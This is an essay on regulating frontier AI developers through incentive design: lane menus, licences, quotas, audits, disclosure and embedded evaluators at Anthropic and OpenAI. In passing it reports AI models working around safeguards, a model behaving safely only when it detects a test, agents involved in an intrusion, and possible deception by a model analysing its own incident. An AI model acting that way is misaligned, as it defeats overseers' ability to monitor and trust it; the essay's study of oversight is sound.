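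AI developers report frequently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, and the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were out by 1 September. But successive ratings are not independent tests of a developer's honesty. Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk "very low" partly because it had already given that rating to Fable 5, a more capable model, and had found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. If the rating for Fable 5 was wrong, the one for Opus 5 probably was too.

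Checking forecasts against outcomes is a bigger problem. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave developers no chance to learn from accidents as other industries have. Smaller failures produce results sooner. Anthropic reported that its monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. As with breakouts, readers could soon check a forecast of this rate, but only if they trusted the developer's monitoring.

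Developers' past ratings are on the public record, but they are hard to judge. If an incident follows a rating of "very low", the developer can always say that very low did not mean zero. Because the terms are undefined, even a long series of these ratings could not be proved inaccurate, as a long series of numerical forecasts could. Developers also revise the policies behind their ratings. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. A regulator could fix much of this cheaply by requiring numerical definitions and keeping every version of the policies.

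Developers differ in how long they expect to need a good reputation. A company preparing to go public has reason to protect its name for years, but one that is running out of money, or that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, may care only about its next release. The staff who write a risk report may also leave before anyone can judge it. Marinovic and colleagues cite research by Lily Fang and Ayako Yasuda (2009), who found that stock analysts' personal reputations restrained them when their employers had conflicts of interest. A regulator could similarly ask a named safety lead to sign each estimate, so that a poor record would follow that person to the next job. But the safety lead would still depend on the current employer, and might fear displeasing it more than having a poor record.

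### Whose good opinion counts

Even a developer with a long future may gain more from sounding reassuring than from being accurate. Regulators and prospective staff may reward candour, but rivals can quote an admission to customers, and some can also use it to justify taking more risk themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their own risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to weaken across the industry. If one of them admits that its models are riskier than it had thought, the others' models will look safer by comparison, even though they haven't changed.

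Admitting a risk may lead to delays of the kind Anthropic warned about in its filing, which would make the company less attractive to investors. But investors also dislike hidden problems, and some may trust a company more for disclosing them.

According to Marinovic and colleagues, Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) found that stock analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers than others who were equally accurate. That optimism could help the analysts' employers win business from the companies they covered. A safety team's managers may similarly value a reassuring estimate because it helps them release a model.

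Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2010) used mergers between brokerage firms, which left fewer analysts covering the same company, and found that analysts showed less of this bias when they had more competitors. Competition between AI developers would not have the same effect, because each developer rates its own models. The panel of outside evaluators suggested earlier would be a closer equivalent, as long as the developer could not choose its members.

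## Using regulatory treatment in place of payments

A regulator that cannot impose fines or rely on a developer's concern for its reputation still decides how quickly to review a model, how freely the developer may sell it, how often inspectors visit and whether an incident leads to a suspension. These decisions can partly replace payments if they disadvantage a developer whose model is dangerous more than one whose model is safe.

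Regulatory treatment can replace payments only if a developer's expected loss from it rises with how likely the developer considers an incident. A suspension after an incident meets this condition, because a developer that considers an incident ten times as likely expects to lose ten times as much. A delay that burdens every developer equally does not meet it.

### A fast lane and a slow lane

Suppose developers can choose between a fast lane and a slow lane. Value is measured in units of $10 million, so immediate release is worth 10, as before. In the fast lane, the developer releases its model at once, but an incident leads to a suspension that costs the developer 150. In the slow lane, outside testers examine the model first and the developer fixes what they find. The delay reduces the value of release to 4, but the fixes remove the danger.

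| Developer's risk estimate | Fast lane, suspension costs 150 | Fast lane, suspension costs 50 | Slow lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 4 |
| 10% | −5 | 5 | 4 |

With the larger suspension, the safer developer takes the fast lane and the riskier one takes the slow lane. Neither has to state a number, because their choices show roughly what each believes. If the law caps the suspension at 50, both take the fast lane, and the regulator learns nothing from their choices.

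In general, let F be the value of the fast lane, S the value of the slow lane and L the cost of the suspension. A developer with risk p takes the fast lane if F − pL is greater than S, which means that

p < (F − S)/L

The menu separates two developers if this cutoff lies between their risks. The cutoff is 4% with the larger suspension and 12% with the smaller one.

A regulator with weak penalties can make the slow lane more attractive instead. If the slow lane is worth 6, a suspension costing 50 gives a cutoff of 8% and separates the two developers again. To enforce the 2% limit, the regulator would need a suspension costing $5 billion if the only alternative to the fast lane were refusal, but $3 billion if the alternative were a slow lane worth 4. However, the regulator can't make the slow lane shorter than the time needed to make the model safe. It must also know roughly how much each lane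 is worth to the developer and how much a suspension would cost it.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a different penalty. Two companies race to bring a new AI capability to market, and a regulator slows down any company it catches neglecting safety. In the model, a company slowed to half the normal safe speed still beats a careful rival one time in three, so a mild slowdown may not deter neglect.

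Bova and colleagues' model also includes private regulators, whose efforts the companies can observe. If the government pays these regulators only for catching unsafe companies, those who are good at detection earn little, because companies behave well when they see effective regulators. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying the regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

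### Licences that grow with the evidence

Drug regulators face a similar problem, since a company that knows its drug doesn't work may still hope to pass a trial by luck. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a $10 million trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, but if approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If every company ran a trial, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

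The solution is a menu of licences, each of which caps the company's profit at a level that depends on the trial result. The company may pick any licence that, for an ineffective drug, would be worth no more on average than the trial costs. If the trial costs $10 million, a company with a $100 million market can choose a test that an ineffective drug has a 10% chance of passing. A company with a $1 billion market would choose a test with a 1% chance, because the looser test would cap its profit at $100 million.

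The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how much approval is worth, a requirement that was a serious obstacle for the scoring schemes. Bates and colleagues prove that these menus give the regulator the best possible worst-case result when it doesn't know how many companies are bluffing.

They also estimate whether bluffing would be profitable under simplified versions of the approval routes at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that trials cost $50 million in total.

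| Evidence required | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

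The third route is looser than usual FDA practice, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and the FDA's other checks. It also assumes that the company knows whether its drug works. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) instead assumes that the company knows only the probability that its product will fail, which is much closer to a developer's risk estimate. The regulator offers tests at different costs to get the company to reveal that probability.

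*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the approach to approval in stages, as evidence arrives. A running score that starts at 1 measures the evidence. A bad product has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching a score of 4, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100. If testing costs $10 million, the regulator could allow a limited release worth $20 million at a score of 4 and a wider release worth another $500 million at 100. A company with a bad product would expect at most $5 million from each stage, or $10 million in total, so it could not expect to profit by testing until it got lucky.

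An AI regulator using these licences would need a way to cap what a developer gains from release, perhaps by limiting the number of users. The FDA has no power to cap profits. The developer must also pay the entry cost after it learns how safe its model is, so money already spent on training doesn't count. If the tests cost $1 million and release is worth $100 million, a dangerous model must have no more than a 1% chance of passing.

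### Which safety standards a menu can enforce

Bates and colleagues take the safety standard as given and ask which licences will deter bluffing. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which standards can be enforced by a menu of licences at all. They want every company that meets the standard to find a profitable licence, and every company that fails it to stay out because it cannot expect to recover its entry fee.

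Each model has a probability distribution over its possible test results. The main theorem is that a menu meeting both goals exists if and only if the failing distributions form a closed and convex set, known as a credal set. Convex means that any random mixture of failing models must also fail, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

A checklist can easily break this condition. Suppose a model fails the standard if at least 6% of its test runs end in a cybersecurity failure, or at least 6% end in a biosecurity failure. One model has 10% cybersecurity failures and no biosecurity failures, and another has the reverse. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random will record 5% of each kind and meet the standard, though 10% of its runs still end in a failure.

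No menu can exclude both models and admit the mixture, because a licence's average value to the mixture is halfway between its values to the two models. If neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator could close the loophole by limiting total failures to below 6%, but this would exclude a company with 4% of one kind and 3% of the other, which met the original standard. A limit on a single probability, such as the 2% rule, avoids the problem because any mixture of models above 2% is also above 2%.

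Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a simulated company mixed three forbidden distributions equally. The company got a licence from a regulator that compared the result with each forbidden distribution separately, but not from one that also tested against their mixtures.

The second used image classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by relying on the background. A classifier trained to resist this shortcut earned the maximum licence of 250 against an entry fee of 15, while an ordinary one earned less than the fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

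The third simulated a limit on how differently a model treats two groups of people. The regulator's statistic could overstate the difference, so some companies close to the limit might stay out unnecessarily, but companies that clearly met the standard still took part.

These experiments check that the licences behave as the mathematics predicts, but no real company had to decide whether to enter a market. The theory also assumes that the evidence reflects how a model behaves in use. If a dangerous model behaves safely whenever it detects a test, it produces the same evidence as a safe one, so no menu can separate them.

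### Letting the developer choose within limits

A regulator can also set limits and let the developer choose within them. Economists call this delegation, and Bengt Holmström began its formal study in the 1970s. On the earlier scale of restrictions from 0 to 1, the regulator wants the right level, x, and the developer wants x − 0.1. If the regulator sets a minimum of 0.1 and promises to accept any higher level, a developer whose model warrants 0.6 chooses 0.5. A developer whose model warrants 0.15 would prefer 0.05 but has to accept 0.1.

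Compared with imposing 0.5 on everyone, this reduces the regulator's average squared error by 90%. The two vague messages that cheap talk could support reduced it by 63%. If the conflict of interest rises from 0.1 to 0.25, cheap talk becomes useless, but a minimum of 0.25 still halves the error. If the conflict reaches 0.5, delegation is no better than imposing 0.5 on everyone, because the best minimum is 0.5 and every developer chooses it. A developer that wants no restrictions, however dangerous its model, will always choose the minimum.

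Delegation can produce honest reports as well as choices. The regulator could ask for x and promise to impose x − 0.1 or the minimum, whichever is higher, and no developer would gain by misreporting. But the regulator must keep this promise even when it learns from a report of 0.6 that 0.5 is too lax, because otherwise the reports are only cheap talk.

In this example, a single minimum is the best limit the regulator can set. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed that in other cases the regulator should also forbid some choices in the middle. A developer that must choose between light and heavy restrictions may accept the heavy ones when it would otherwise have chosen something in between.

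### Rationing how often a developer can say "low"

Suppose a regulator lists 20 hazards and asks a developer to rate each as high or low. Each high rating requires costly safeguards, so the developer rates every hazard low. The regulator could instead require the developer to rate exactly four hazards as high.

Suppose each safeguard costs the developer 5 and prevents an incident that would cost it 20. Without safeguards, a dangerous hazard has a 10% chance of causing an incident and a minor one has a 1% chance. A safeguard therefore saves the developer an average of 2 on a dangerous hazard and 0.2 on a minor one. Both are less than 5, so the developer would rather have no safeguards. But if a quota requires it to pay for four, it does best to put them on the four most dangerous hazards, so it ranks the hazards honestly.

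Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005). In one of their examples, two people vote on many separate issues. Each would like to claim strong feelings every time, but if they can do so on only half the issues, they save the claim for those they care about most. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed that as the number of independent decisions grows, the share of wrong outcomes approaches zero without any payments. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel corrected a bound in the published article in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022), but the main theorem still holds.

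According to *Role of Linking Mechanisms in Multitask Agency with Hidden Information* (Matsushima, Miyazaki and Yagi, 2010), quotas can achieve almost exactly what payments based on reports could when a single reporter has many similar tasks. Both methods fail if the reporter can gain by shuffling its answers among the tasks. Suppose a high mark requires a safeguard that costs the developer 5 on a dangerous hazard but only 1 on a minor one. After subtracting the savings from prevented incidents, the net cost is 3 on a dangerous hazard and 0.8 on a minor one, so the developer gives its four high marks to minor hazards. It might do the same if admitting a serious hazard would help someone sue it.

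Matsushima and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm (2008) in which such mechanisms worked well. But a regulator of AI developers would have trouble meeting the conditions these mechanisms require.

A quota on high marks would need to cover many decisions to be accurate. Suppose a developer must mark exactly four of 20 hazards as high, and each hazard independently has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Exactly four will be dangerous only 22% of the time, so even a developer that is as honest as the quota allows will mislabel an average of 7% of the hazards. The average is 13% with five hazards and one high mark, and about 2% with 200 hazards and 40 high marks. A quota on whole releases would be even less accurate, because a developer may take years to release 20 models.

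The hazards must also be independent. Suppose one hidden flaw, such as an ability to evade monitoring, makes all 20 hazards dangerous at once, and there is a 20% chance that the model has it. The quota then mislabels 16 hazards when the flaw is present and four when it is absent, an average of 32%, and a longer list of hazards would not help. The regulator would make fewer mistakes by rating every hazard low, which would mislabel an average of only 20%.

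Finally, the regulator must know how many hazards to expect. If the quota is four but eight hazards are dangerous, the developer marks the worst four and leaves the other four without safeguards. The developer's choices show which hazards are worse than others but not how large each one is, which the regulator would need to know to apply a 2% limit.

### Future treatment as a currency

A regulator can extend the same idea over time by making developers give up future favours in return for one now. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) gives the best such scheme for someone who repeatedly asks for the same thing.

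Suppose a developer's release each quarter is equally likely to be urgent or not. A fast review is worth 10 to the developer if the release is urgent and 4 if it isn't. The regulator loses 6 by granting one, so it wants to do so only for urgent releases, but the developer would always like one. The regulator gives the developer a balance of credit. Each quarter it deducts 3, deducts another 4 if the developer claims a fast review, and then adds interest at the developer's discount rate.

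If the developer values each quarter 5% less than the one before, a balance of 80 falls to about 77 after a claim and rises to about 81 otherwise. By making a claim, the developer gives up exactly what a non-urgent review is worth, so it has no reason to exaggerate. In a later version, *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2020) describe the balance as the number of times in a row the person may claim.

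The regulator makes the right decision each quarter until the balance gets close to zero or its upper limit, and the balance eventually reaches one or the other. After that, the developer gets either no more fast reviews or one every quarter forever. In this example, if the regulator sets the best starting balance, the developer has a 56% chance of permanently losing fast reviews and a 44% chance of permanently getting one every quarter.

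A regulator would find it hard to refuse a fast review for an urgent security fix on the grounds that the developer had used up its balance years earlier. The developer has no reason to save its claims if it expects the regulator to relent, expects a new government to cancel the balances, or cares only about its next model.

The scheme also works only if some of the developer's releases are less urgent than others. If all are urgent, it never has a quiet quarter in which to give up a review. A more basic problem is that the scheme reveals how much the developer wants speed, which may have little to do with how dangerous its model is. It would help reveal risk only if the developer wanted speed less when its model was more dangerous.

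A points system might let regulators rely less on their own promises. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proposes giving users points, called karma, that improve their future access to a shared resource. The points have value because users ration them, so no central authority has to promise each user a particular level of future benefit. Developers could use such points to compete for places in a review queue, though the regulator would still have to honour them.

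### Counting the waste

Delays and suspensions, unlike fines, make a developer lose something that nobody else receives. Economists call such losses "money burning" when people bear them to signal what they want, as *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) explains.

Suppose 80% of the developers choosing between the two lanes have a 1% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. With the larger suspension, each safer developer loses an average of $15 million to suspensions, and each riskier one loses $60 million by taking the slow lane. The average loss is $24 million per model. Replacing the suspension with an equally large fine would halve this loss to $12 million.

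The loss may still be worthwhile. Compared with putting every model in the fast lane without penalties, the menu prevents two incidents for every 100 models, so it is worth its cost if an incident would cost the public more than $1.2 billion. But if an incident would cost more than $4.5 billion, even a 1% risk is worse than the delay, and the regulator should put every model in the slow lane. The regulator should therefore not offer a fast lane at the $5 billion assumed in earlier examples.

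Burdens that do nothing for safety are especially wasteful in the slow lane. If pointless paperwork reduces the slow lane's value from 4 to 2, every riskier developer that takes it loses another 2. The fast lane also becomes more tempting, and the cutoff rises from 4% to 5.3%. Extra requirements in the fast lane can help separate risky developers from safe ones, but only if they burden the risky ones more. Inspections can meet this condition because a company with more to hide stands to lose more from being inspected.

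## Audits and evidence that can be checked

An inspection can expose a false report before any incident happens, so a regulator that inspects often enough can deter lies with a much smaller penalty than the $5 billion fine for an incident.

### How often a regulator must check

Suppose a false report gains the developer g, and the regulator inspects each report with probability q. An inspection that exposes the lie removes the gain and costs the developer a further L. On average, lying is then worth (1 − q)g − qL. A developer that gets nothing for honesty has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which means that

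q ≥ g/(g + L)

| Extra loss if caught, when approval is worth $100 million | Share of reports to inspect |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $100 million | 50% |
| $900 million | 10% |
| $4.9 billion | 2% |

If the regulator can threaten only to refuse the developer's next model, also worth $100 million, the worst penalty equals the gain from a false report, so the regulator must inspect half of the reports. That requires many inspections, but the regulator no longer has to threaten to refuse 50 future releases.

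The formula holds only if inspecting a false report always exposes the lie before the developer has profited from it. If inspections expose only a fraction d of lies, q × d must reach g/(g + L). When the penalty equals the gain, an inspector who catches 60% of lies has to check 83% of reports, and one who catches fewer than half cannot deter lying even by checking every report. If inspectors catch every lie, but only after the developer has earned half of its gain, the share of reports they must check rises from 50% to 67% with the same penalty.

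Inspectors of AI models probably miss a lot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little information and only days to work. Two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

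Inspectors can also accuse honest developers by mistake. Suppose they wrongly accuse 5% of the honest developers they check and catch 60% of lies. Even if the regulator inspects no more often than it must, a developer with a safe model loses $8.3 million on average. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because although the regulator can then inspect less often, each mistake costs the developer more.

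Inspections that deter lying find no false reports, so they seem pointless. Suppose an inspection costs $3 million, and stopping a model with a 5% risk saves the public $150 million. A regulator that decides case by case will inspect only if it expects at least 2% of reports to be false, so some developers will keep lying. The regulator can avoid this by fixing the inspection rate in advance or by posting inspectors permanently. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at every power plant (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

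### Which reports to check

Robert Townsend (1979) studied a lender who can discover a borrower's income only by paying for an audit. When audits cannot be random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they can't pay it. The lender has no reason to audit the others, because nobody gains by falsely claiming to be able to pay.

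A developer has a motive to understate its model's risk, so a regulator can accept every admission of danger and inspect only reports that put the risk at 2% or less. If 80% of models have a 1% risk, the rest have a 5% risk, and developers report honestly, inspecting half of the low-risk reports means inspecting 40% of all reports.

Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman (2014) studied how to award a prize that several people want when the person awarding it can check their claims but cannot charge them. Suppose a regulator has one place left in a fast review queue and wants to give it to the model with the greatest public benefit. Checking a claim costs $5 million. The regulator names developer A as the favourite and sets a threshold of $40 million. If no other developer claims a benefit above $45 million (the threshold plus the cost of a check), A gets the place unchecked. Otherwise,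 the regulator checks the developer with the highest claim, which may be A, and gives that developer the place if the claim is true.

The other developers cannot win without a check, so lying gets them nothing. When A wins unchecked, its own claim has not affected the result. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that a scheme of this form, with the right favourite and threshold, is the best available. The regulator makes at most one check, but it sometimes gives the place to A when another model would have been slightly better. A public body might also struggle to justify having a favourite.

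Often an inspector can check only part of a claim. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004) studied a case in which a speaker's request depends on two facts and the listener can check only one. Suppose a model has a containment score and a monitoring score, each between 0 and 100, and every combination is equally likely. The regulator wants to approve models whose scores total at least 100, but has time to verify only one score. If it always verifies containment and requires at least 50, it makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If it verifies whichever score the developer chooses and requires at least 67, it is wrong only 17% of the time.

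The second rule works better because a developer that can't prove a high score on either measure probably has a low total. But it still approves a model that scores 70 and 10 and rejects one that scores 60 and 60. It also assumes the verified score is genuine, and coaching for the test would undermine that assumption.

### Why silence should look suspicious

Developers may also volunteer evidence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that competition for a good opinion can force parties to disclose almost everything, provided nobody can fake the evidence and disclosure costs nothing.

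Suppose an independent laboratory has given each model a safety grade from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest, and developers can choose whether to publish their grade. If the public assumed that a silent developer had an average grade of 3, those with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The average among the silent would then be 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would leave grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would also publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and it would end with everyone knowing that a silent developer had a 1.

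The process stops early if some developers have no grade to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all models are untested. Developers with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent, because the public can't distinguish them from untested developers and the average grade of the silent group is about 2.6. Developers with a 3 or more still publish. If only 10% of models are untested, only developers with a 1 stay silent, and the public treats them as if they had a 1.7.

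A regulator can restore the pressure to disclose by making tests compulsory or by requiring developers to register each test before running it. The public then knows that a result exists, even if it doesn't know what the result is.

Unravelling also requires an audience that is suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second participant then guessed the number. The first earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. People tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. The public rarely gets such feedback about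 AI risk.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence of a similar pattern in markets outside the laboratory, where makers of healthier foods disclose nutritional information voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often don't. Mandatory labels change what people buy. But disclosure can also have unwelcome effects. Public report cards, for example, led healthcare providers to be more selective about patients.

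Erlei and colleagues also ran their own experiment on AI. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had scores for its accuracy and the quality of its data. Some participants saw neither score, others saw only accuracy, and one group saw both.

Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing accuracy alone helped people choose better systems, though it didn't make them use AI more often. The improvement in choices was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it shrank when most systems were poor. Participants who saw both scores avoided the poor systems, yet they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time and earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

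The experimenters decided what each group saw, so the study shows how people use disclosures, not whether companies would make them. It suggests that a regulator should not expect more disclosure to lead automatically to better decisions. The study's accuracy scores were also true by design, whereas in AI someone has to check such scores.

### Letting evaluators inside

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors. This gives the regulator a better chance of catching a false claim, because the evaluators can compare what the company tells them with what they see.

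The first such assessment took place at Anthropic, where a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR published its account on 26 March 2026. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. However, Charnock and colleagues found no formal procedure in METR's public report for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act. The two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

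The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work.

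The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They began with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 records from a broader search.

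METR then tested whether its data was complete. It randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor can use this kind of check to detect missing evidence without seeing everything, though METR still depended on OpenAI to provide the messages.

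Another weakness was that the investigators had too much data to read in full and relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse much of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident. METR found mistakes in the model's analysis and, although it noticed no deliberate deception, could not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. At the top of the report, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. A statement like this limits what a company can hide through redaction, because readers would be alerted if the statement were missing.

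### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give evaluators employee-like access too.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its results. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's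 approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who will study different parts of the company's safety work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

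| Assessment | People and time | What the company can remove from the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Narrowly defined material; METR can publicly question redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

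Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers agreed. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' copy of the story. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

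OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the approval rule makes it harder for employees to share concerns that managers would rather keep quiet. Hearing such concerns is one of the main reasons to send evaluators inside a company.

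Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In theory, readers should then suspect the worst, as they should when a developer hides its grade, but OpenAI might also decline because a statement was wrong or would reveal a trade secret. The more plausible these innocent reasons are, the more bad news OpenAI can withhold without raising suspicion, just as a model with a low, undisclosed grade can be mistaken for one that was never tested.

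Neither company has committed to the full set of arrangements that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months and a named senior employee who is accountable for the company's response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and eventually to a government body. Involving government would change the incentives most, because a board whose company profits from a release may be reluctant to block it. It could also make developers less willing to let evaluators in voluntarily.

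### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Laws are beginning to require outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

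An auditor hired by the developer has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a randomised trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran there with the state's environmental regulator, covering 473 plants over two years.

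Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

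The trial changed several rules together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI risk, since a second technician can repeat a measurement, while two skilled evaluators may reasonably disagree about a model. But even with a clear physical quantity to measure, the auditors in Gujarat didn't report most of the violations. Auditors of AI developers rely more on judgement, which makes it easier for them to be lenient.

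An evaluator that takes no payment may still depend on the developer. METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR disclosed in its report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions. Because a developer can withdraw access, access can influence an evaluator much as a fee does.

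The remedy used in Gujarat would address this too. Evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back if a regulator assigned them and guaranteed their access. Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and recommend waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and developers. They also call for an official body to audit the auditors. That body could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, as the technicians in Gujarat did.

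However, random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and few organisations are qualified. METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. The shortage would also make it difficult to replace a lenient auditor, and the developer might wait months for one that understood its systems.

### What an audit can confirm

An auditor can establish facts about the past, including whether a developer ran a test, how often the model failed, whether anyone reviewed the alarms, and whether the published results match the internal ones. The auditor can also check whether the developer followed its own procedures, such as getting the approvals that company policy requires before a release. Brundage and colleagues warn that such findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change, which is a reason to keep evaluators on site.

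Nobody can inspect a developer's sincere estimate of risk in the same way. If a developer reported a 1% risk and an auditor found an internal forecast of 5%, that would be strong evidence of a false report. But a developer that expects auditors to search its files can stop writing such forecasts down. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Lawyers may encourage these habits if they fear that a court will demand the same documents.

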